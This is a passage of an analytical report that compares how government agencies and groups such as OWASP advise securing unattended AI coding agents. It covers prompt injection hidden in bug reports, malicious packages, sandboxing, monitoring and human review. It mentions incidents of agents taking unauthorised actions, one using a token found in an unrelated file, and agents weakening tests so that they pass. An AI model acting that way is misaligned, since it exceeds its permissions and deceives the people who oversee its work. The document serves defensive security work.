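This is a reasonable hope, but agents also increase the amount of code. If they cut its doubling time to 21 months, the defect rate would have to halve over the same period to keep the total number of defects constant. Horne acknowledged that AI tools could make matters worse, and said their makers must design and train them from the outset not to introduce or spread vulnerabilities. That demand is aimed at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and a booking company can do little about it except choose its supplier carefully.

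On the same day, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, published a blog post with more specific proposals. Computer Weekly calls it a "thought leadership" post, so it has even less force than ordinary voluntary guidance. Chismon argued that AI-generated code currently poses intolerable risks for many organisations, but also offers experienced developers "glimpses of a new paradigm" in which they get far more done. As Infosecurity Magazine summarises them, Chismon's six safeguards are:

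- AI models that produce secure code by default;
- proof of where a model came from, to guard against hidden backdoors in its code;
- AI review of all code, whether a person or a model wrote it;
- strict, rule-based limits on what code can do, even if an attacker has compromised it;
- hosting platforms that contain the damage from bad code;
- automated documentation, tests, threat modelling (working out how an attacker might misuse a system) and fuzzing (feeding a program unexpected inputs to find faults).

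These safeguards mainly concern the code the process produces. A well-designed hosting platform would limit what the booking company's new time zone package could do once customers were using it. But the agent had already run that package on a different machine during the tests. The rule-based limits would help there only if the company also applied them to the agent's environment. Chismon prefers such limits, as does David C, the NCSC colleague who recommends them against prompt injection.

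Automated testing is a weaker safeguard when the same agent writes both the code and the tests. The company could have a separate agent write the tests from the bug report, or at least have a person review any change to existing tests.

Chismon wants organisations to start now, for example by using AI to harden old but critical applications whose makers no longer support them. Other suggestions are to have AI rewrite important components in safer programming languages, or maintain the list of web addresses that an application may contact. Few developers have time to keep such a list short and accurate, and an agent could do it every night. But an agent that can edit the list can also add an attacker's address to it, so changes that widen access should still need a person's approval.

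### The NCSC's interim advice on agents

On 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, the NCSC published practical advice for organisations that build or operate AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice.

Agents should always run in sandboxes that control which local and network resources they can reach, according to DIGIT. SC Media UK's *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents* lists further measures. The network should permit only connections on an allowlist. Each agent should have its own identity and short-lived credentials with limited access. Organisations should keep comprehensive logs, be able to stop an agent immediately, and avoid relying only on the safeguards built into a model.

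For particularly high-risk activities, the NCSC considers the most robust approach to be disconnecting the agent's environment entirely and downloading the necessary tools and information beforehand. The booking company's developer would then have to choose a time zone package, look it up and copy it into the agent's environment before going home. The 2024 check of a package's age, popularity and activity would again take place before installation. However, an agent that needed another package overnight would have to stop or manage without it.

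The NCSC also wants human oversight of high-risk activities, with real-time monitoring and the ability to intervene. The company probably wouldn't class a time zone fix as high-risk, but it could use the same method for work on logins or payments. An agent working on the payment code overnight with nobody watching would not meet the NCSC's standard, even in a good sandbox.

### eu-LISA's three layers

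eu-LISA is not a cybersecurity agency, and its report is technology monitoring rather than formal guidance. It wrote the report while changing how it develops software itself. Still, the report describes coding agents more accurately than the British developer guidance does. It divides the market into three tiers:

| Tier | Examples | The developer's role |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants inside an existing code editor | GitHub Copilot, Tabnine | Writes the code, with suggestions |
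| Editors built around AI | Cursor | Works with the AI on changes across several files |
| Autonomous agents | Devin, Claude Code, Codex CLI, OpenHands | Sets the task, coordinates and reviews |

Some products belong in more than one tier, and eu-LISA lists Copilot's agent mode with the autonomous agents. The agency advises organisations to choose a tier that suits how they work and how much operational, regulatory and security risk they can tolerate.

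eu-LISA sorts the security risks into layers. The output layer covers insecure code and invented packages, and the input layer covers confidential code that developers send to a provider. The agent layer covers the risks that arise once a tool can use the file system, run shell commands and browse the web. eu-LISA warns that indirect prompt injection can reach such an agent through any outside tool or source it uses.

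Much of the agent layer concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that provides the agent with a service, such as searching a customer database. Connecting several of a company's internal systems to one agent this way removes some of the separation that protected them from each other, and a single compromised server may affect them all. eu-LISA recommends vetting these servers, restricting access to them, filtering their inputs and monitoring the machines they run on. The booking company's agent may not use any MCP servers, but many developers use them to connect their agents to bug trackers and databases to save time.

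eu-LISA recommends running agents' commands in fully sandboxed cloud environments, so that agents don't interfere directly with production software. It also suggests running agents on an organisation's own infrastructure for "complete isolation", with open-source software such as goose. Running the model and the agent locally keeps confidential code away from outside providers, which may well matter to an agency that handles police and border data. But goose can connect to databases, browsers and other systems, and a machine inside the office network can often reach more of them than a rented virtual machine, so the organisation would still need a sandbox to protect its own systems from the agent.

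eu-LISA also recommends CaMeL, the design by Debenedetti and colleagues that keeps untrusted text from adding steps to an agent's plan. But it lists CaMeL among the measures for the output layer, alongside code scanners, although the design defends against prompt injection. A reader who looked only at the agent layer could miss the strongest defence against prompt injection in the report.

Even eu-LISA doesn't quite describe an unattended run. It writes that autonomous agents carry out their tasks "with the developer reviewing the output produced at each step". Some people do work this way at a terminal, but people usually assign a bug to a background agent so they don't have to review each step.

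### Controls for the four actions

The British and European texts complement each other fairly well:

| What the agent does | UK Government, December 2025 | NCSC, August 2026 | eu-LISA, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs commands | No limit on commands, but no production secrets in the development environment | A sandbox, with network connections refused by default | A sandboxed cloud environment, permission systems and audit logs |
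| Reads strangers' text | Nothing specific | Threat modelling of prompts and tools | Input controls, vetting of connected tools, CaMeL |
| Installs packages | The developer double-checks version numbers | Tools downloaded beforehand for high-risk work | Scans for vulnerable or non-existent packages |
| Opens a pull request | Human review and a protected main branch | A separate identity and short-lived credentials | Mandatory code review with automated scanners |

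The package controls differ most in when they act. eu-LISA's scanners compare a project's packages with lists of known flaws, which works well for old versions, but a package that an attacker registered last week probably isn't on any list yet. A scan in the CI pipeline also runs after the package is installed. A disconnected environment prevents the installation, but few companies will accept that restriction for everyday work. Limiting the agent to a private registry is a reasonable compromise and fits the NCSC's advice on networks.

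Guidance on pull requests differs mainly on whether a person has to read the change. The British government requires a human reviewer. eu-LISA calls for mandatory review but describes it largely in terms of scanning tools, and it expects AI tools to take over some of the work. It lets the people responsible for the code decide how far to trust those tools. A team could therefore meet eu-LISA's recommendation with automated checks alone and still not meet the British requirement.

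Neither the British developer guidance nor the eu-LISA report includes an example that follows a coding agent's task from the first instruction to the merge. Such an example would have raised questions that are easy to miss in separate lists of risks and controls. For instance, a company might follow eu-LISA's advice and run its agent in a sandboxed cloud environment, while its CI pipeline still runs the agent's code outside that sandbox, possibly with production secrets. The British rule about keeping secrets out of development environments would help only if the company realised it should apply to the pipeline too.

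## How long the lag is, why it arises and whether it matters

A company has to combine several documents to cover an overnight run, because most of them address one or two of the agent's actions well and the rest vaguely. The table below compares six documents. It omits those from October 2026, which came too late to be the first to cover any of the four actions.

A cell is marked "specific control" if the document contains a measure that a software team can apply to that action without adapting it, and that protects the team even when nobody is watching. Mandatory approval qualifies because the action can't happen until someone approves it, but the British advice to double-check version numbers does not, because the agent installs the package whether or not anyone checks. A cell is marked "general principle" if the advice is relevant to the action, but the team has to work out how to apply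 it to a coding agent or has to be present for it to work.

| What the agent does | ANSSI, April 2024 | ANSSI and BSI, October 2024 | UK Government, December 2025 | ASD and partners, May 2026 | eu-LISA, June 2026 | NCSC, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs commands | Specific control | General principle | General principle | Specific control | Specific control | Specific control |
| Reads strangers' text | Specific control | General principle | Absent | General principle | Specific control | General principle |
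| Installs packages | General principle | Specific control | General principle | General principle | Specific control | General principle |
| Opens a pull request | Specific control | General principle | Specific control | General principle | Specific control | General principle |

Some of these marks are debatable. The package list and sandbox that ANSSI and the BSI suggested in 2024 suit agents too, so their cell for packages reads "specific control". The sandbox would also limit every other command an agent runs. But the two agencies proposed it as protection against malicious libraries, so a reader looking for rules on commands could easily miss it. The cell for commands therefore reads "general principle".

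The joint agent guidance raises a similar problem with packages. ASD and its partners recommend an approved list of tools and versions, but this is not a specific control on packages, because the list covers npm and not the packages that npm installs. A reader who took "tools" to include packages would mark this cell differently.

Only one of the 24 cells is marked "absent". The agencies have nearly always written something relevant to each action, but they usually haven't applied their advice to coding agents. eu-LISA is the only agency with a specific control in every row, and it isn't a cybersecurity agency.

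### Measuring the lag

The simplest way to measure the lag is to count from 4 October 2024, when ANSSI published the Franco-German guidance. ASD and its partners followed nearly 19 months later, on 1 May 2026. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published its advice on AI-written code on 26 October 2026, nearly 25 months after the Franco-German guidance.

These figures somewhat overstate the agencies' delay, because they count from a date before there was much to write about. OpenAI released the first of the big companies' background agents on 16 May 2025. The joint agent guidance came out 11 and a half months after that, and the Canadian guidance just over 17 months after.

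Another measure is the time from that launch to the first specific control for each action. The answer depends heavily on whether a ban counts:

| What the agent does | First specific control, counting bans | First specific control that allows unattended work |
|---|---|---|
| Runs commands | ANSSI, 12 months before the launch | ASD and partners, 11 months after |
| Reads strangers' text | ANSSI, 12 months before | eu-LISA, about 13 months after |
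| Installs packages | ANSSI and BSI, 7 months before | ANSSI and BSI, 7 months before |
| Opens a pull request | ANSSI, 12 months before | UK Government, at most 7 months after |

If a ban counts as guidance, there was no lag, because ANSSI issued its ban a year before the launch. But a ban doesn't help the many companies that have decided to use agents anyway, so the right-hand column seems the better measure. It shows a lag of about a year for commands and strangers' text, a few months for pull requests, and none for packages.

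The lag would be shorter if blog posts and consultation drafts counted as guidance. David C's rule about lowering a model's privileges, which would then count as a specific control, appeared in a blog post less than seven months after the launch. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore opened a consultation on securing AI agents on 22 October 2025, five months after the launch, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity Agency opened consultation on addendum to guidelines and companion guide*. The agency's *Securing Agentic AI* includes app development and coding assistants among its worked examples. A consultation draft isn't settled advice, but any company could read it and borrow from it.

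### Why the advice came late

**Joint drafting** takes time. ANSSI and the BSI last recorded looking up an online source on 14 June 2024, last updated their text in September and published it in October, so two agencies needed nearly four months to turn their research into a 16-page document. Six agencies in five countries presumably needed longer. But ASD and its partners were still adding to their document fairly late, since its reading list links to NSA papers posted in January 2026. Drafting and sign-off could plausibly explain four to six months of the delay, but hardly a year.

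Agencies can also move faster when they have a reason to. NIST, the NSA and CISA issued their practices in October, within months of the summer's incidents, and Britain's NCSC published interim advice in August while still working on the formal version.

Staff cuts at CISA may have slowed its work, but they can't explain much of the delay, because the Australian, British and Canadian agencies shared it. CISA still signed on to both the joint agent guidance and the October practices.

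A shortage of expertise is a more general possible cause. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, held a meeting of experts for its report *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). They named outdated frameworks, the rapid pace of AI and a lack of AI skills among the obstacles to using AI in cyber defence. GAO also made closing gaps in cybersecurity guidance one of its four policy goals. This evidence is only indirect, because the experts were discussing people who defend networks with AI, and those who write guidance may have different problems.

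**Immature standards**, which ASD and its partners acknowledge, are another likely cause. Specialists were still arguing over basic questions in the summer of 2026. *NCC Group maps security gaps across AI coding agents* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a white paper by Alex Plaskett, who studied Claude Code, Cursor and Codex for the security firm NCC Group. Plaskett tried to separate intended behaviour from real vulnerabilities, a distinction that has often been unclear because coding agents exist to execute commands. An agency can't easily tell companies to block behaviour that the maker considers a feature.

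This explains the row for strangers' text fairly well, since nobody has found a complete defence against prompt injection. It doesn't explain the row for packages, because lists of permitted packages, private registries and lockfiles were all familiar before coding agents existed.

The gap on packages more likely arises because agencies divide the subject between documents. The joint agent guidance covers an agent's own components and leaves ordinary dependencies to secure development frameworks, which were generally written when people chose the packages. Neither covers an agent that adds a package to somebody else's software, and each group of writers could reasonably have assumed the other was covering it. Similarly, ANSSI's ban on automatic execution appears in its general guide but not in the Franco-German one.

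**A preference for advice that lasts** probably also contributes to the lag, although this is an inference from the documents themselves. Agencies revise their documents slowly, so details go out of date, as the models in the British developer guidance have. An instruction to leave Claude Code's approval prompts at their default setting would have been sound in February 2026 but wrong by the autumn, because Anthropic had changed the default. Guidance covering half a dozen tools would have many such details to keep current, which would help explain why six agencies preferred to write "least privilege".

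However, a government body can give exact instructions if it publishes them somewhere it can easily edit. HMCTS's *Agentic Coding*, a page of developer standards from the courts and tribunals service for England and Wales, requires teams to isolate agents in a devcontainer, which runs the code editor inside a container. It also requires automated tests and code quality checks, and forbids secrets in prompts. The courts service writes for its own developers, so it knows which tools they use and doesn't have to agree the wording with five other agencies.

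### Are principles enough?

Security specialists who think established principles already cover coding agents and those who think developers need exact settings can both quote the joint agent guidance. In it, ASD and its partners call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and tell organisations to protect them with proven methods, including defence in depth (several overlapping safeguards), access management and continuous monitoring. But the agencies also acknowledge that governance mechanisms designed for people "do not always translate effectively" to agents.

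The booking company's overnight run is a reasonable test. Suppose the developer knows the principles well but has read nothing about coding agents:

- **Commands.** Least privilege leads almost directly to the right answer. The developer would treat the agent like a contractor on a first day, with a separate machine and no production passwords.
- **Strangers' text.** The usual principle is to validate input, which works when the input has an expected format, such as a date. A bug report has none. The principle also doesn't tell the developer that GitHub's page hides HTML comments from people while the agent receives them.
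- **Packages.** Verifying outside components is the right idea. But the developer is used to choosing packages personally, and has to realise that the agent will choose one at seven in the evening.
- **The pull request.** Separation of duties leads to a second reviewer before the merge. It doesn't reveal that the CI pipeline may run the code, with the company's secrets, before that reviewer sees it.

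The principles are correct in all four cases. In the last three, the developer also needs a fact about how coding tools work, which can't be deduced from the principle of least privilege. A bank's security engineers probably know these facts already, but a five-person company may first learn them from an accident.

Suppose instead that the developer follows a list of settings without understanding the reasons for them. OWASP names the instruction files that steer popular agents, such as `CLAUDE.md` and `.cursorrules`, and wants companies to review changes to them as carefully as changes to the pipeline. If the booking company switches to a new tool whose file isn't on the list, the developer will leave that file unprotected. OWASP also recommends blocking an agent's access to credential stores and login keys. A developer who blocked only the usual locations would have missed the token that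 PocketOS's agent found in an unrelated file, while one who understood the principle would have asked what the token could do.

So developers need some of both, but the agencies have supplied much more of one than the other. Advice can also be definite without naming a product, so the choice is less stark than the dispute suggests. According to DIGIT, the NCSC's interim advice describes levels of isolation, from an agent that runs alongside other work with no separation to one on dedicated hardware. The booking company can choose a level and check that it has met it, and the levels will still make sense when today's tools are gone.

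Singapore's approach adds an example to the principles. Its agency suggests mapping an agent's workflow to find where an attacker could get in. If the booking company mapped the route from bug report to merge, it would probably notice that the pipeline runs before the review. In its feedback on the draft, the American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore (AmChamSG, 2026) praised the practical scenarios and case studies and welcomed the confirmation that the document wasn't mandatory. That is one business group's opinion, but it suggests that companies don't mind detailed advice as long as it is voluntary.

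### OWASP, OpenSSF and the vendors

Companies that want settings now get them mostly from outside government. OWASP's cheat sheet is the closest thing to a manual for the four actions. OWASP starts from the observation that many developers run agents with automatic approval and their own full permissions, and then gives instructions that a team could put into practice almost directly:

- Treat packages less than 30 days old with suspicion, and have a check before installation block any below a minimum age.
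- Make the CI pipeline flag deleted tests and tests with fewer assertions, the statements that specify what the result should be.
- Pin outside GitHub Actions components to an exact commit, because their owners can move a version tag to different code.
- Don't rely on `.gitignore` to hide files from an agent. It affects only git, and AI tools read the disk directly.

With these in place, the booking company's developer would wake up to a warning if the agent had weakened one of the two failing tests. But some of the cheat sheet's advice, such as looking up a package's download count and maintainers before installing it, still assumes that someone is present.

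OWASP has no product to defend, and its advice on coding agents is more precise than any agency's. But it has less authority than a national agency, so a buyer or auditor has less reason to accept its cheat sheet as a standard. ASD and its partner agencies give OWASP some authority by recommending its lists of AI risks for threat modelling. Those lists are separate from the cheat sheet, though, and a company would have to connect the two itself.

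The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published a guide on 1 August 2025 with text that developers can paste into an assistant's standing instructions (OpenSSF, 2025). Most of the guide concerns the code that the model writes, such as checking user input and never including passwords. It includes specific advice for individual programming languages, such as which C functions to avoid. It offers little guidance on what an agent does while it works.

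A model may also fail to follow an instruction in a prompt. OpenSSF advises developers to tell the model not to add dependencies "that may be malicious or hallucinated", but a model that knew which packages were hallucinated wouldn't suggest them. The sample text also includes an instruction to "run or simulate" security scanners and revise the code until it passes. Running a real scanner is useful, but a simulated scan is only the model's guess about what a scanner would find, so passing it is weak evidence that the code is secure.

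One instruction in the sample text, to prefer the latest stable release of a package, could have done harm. It is a sensible way to avoid old flaws, but less than four weeks after the guide came out, the latest releases of Nx were malicious.

OpenSSF acknowledges that its recommendations are based on expert opinion and the literature, and it invites people to experiment. It cites the 2024 Franco-German guidance several times, including for the 40% vulnerability figure, which comes from a 2022 study of an early version of Copilot. The 2024 guidance therefore still shapes what developers tell their assistants, even where the evidence is old.

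Vendors' documentation is the most specific, because the company that makes a tool knows every setting. Other technology companies also write about coding agents. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, for example, warns that hostile instructions can reach an agent even through a project's git history.

Vendors are less independent, however, and Anthropic's research on approval fatigue is an example. A vendor can call a weakness intended behaviour and leave customers to deal with it, so outside work like Plaskett's is valuable. Each manual also covers only one product, so a company whose developers use three agents has to reconcile three sets of terms and defaults, and do so again when one changes.

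### Would earlier guidance have helped?

The lag probably didn't matter much in the best-documented incidents. PocketOS lost its database in April 2026, shortly before the joint agent guidance came out, but the advice that might have saved it, to limit what a token can do, is much older than coding agents. The malicious Nx packages would have passed the plausibility check that ANSSI and the BSI had already published. Better training of the models has probably stopped more attacks that use instructions hidden in bug reports than any guidance document has.

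A change to a popular tool's default settings reaches far more developers than government guidance does. Agencies might protect more people, and sooner, by pressing a few vendors to turn sandboxes on by default than by publishing guidance.

The lag matters more for companies that must justify their security to others. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Joint Guidance on AI Agent Security Carves a Path to International Standards* says that companies struggled to secure their agents because they lacked neutral frameworks, and that the joint guidance issued in May signals higher government expectations. If that is right, auditors and customers will start asking about agents' credentials and approvals, which they had little official basis to do before. They may still not ask about packages or the pipeline, where the guidance is vaguest.

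The delay also left employees with little guidance to cite when they argued for security spending. If the booking company's developer had wanted a separate machine for the agent in the summer of 2025, and the owner had asked why it was worth the money, the developer could have cited only the vendor's manual or one line about malicious libraries in a document on coding assistants.
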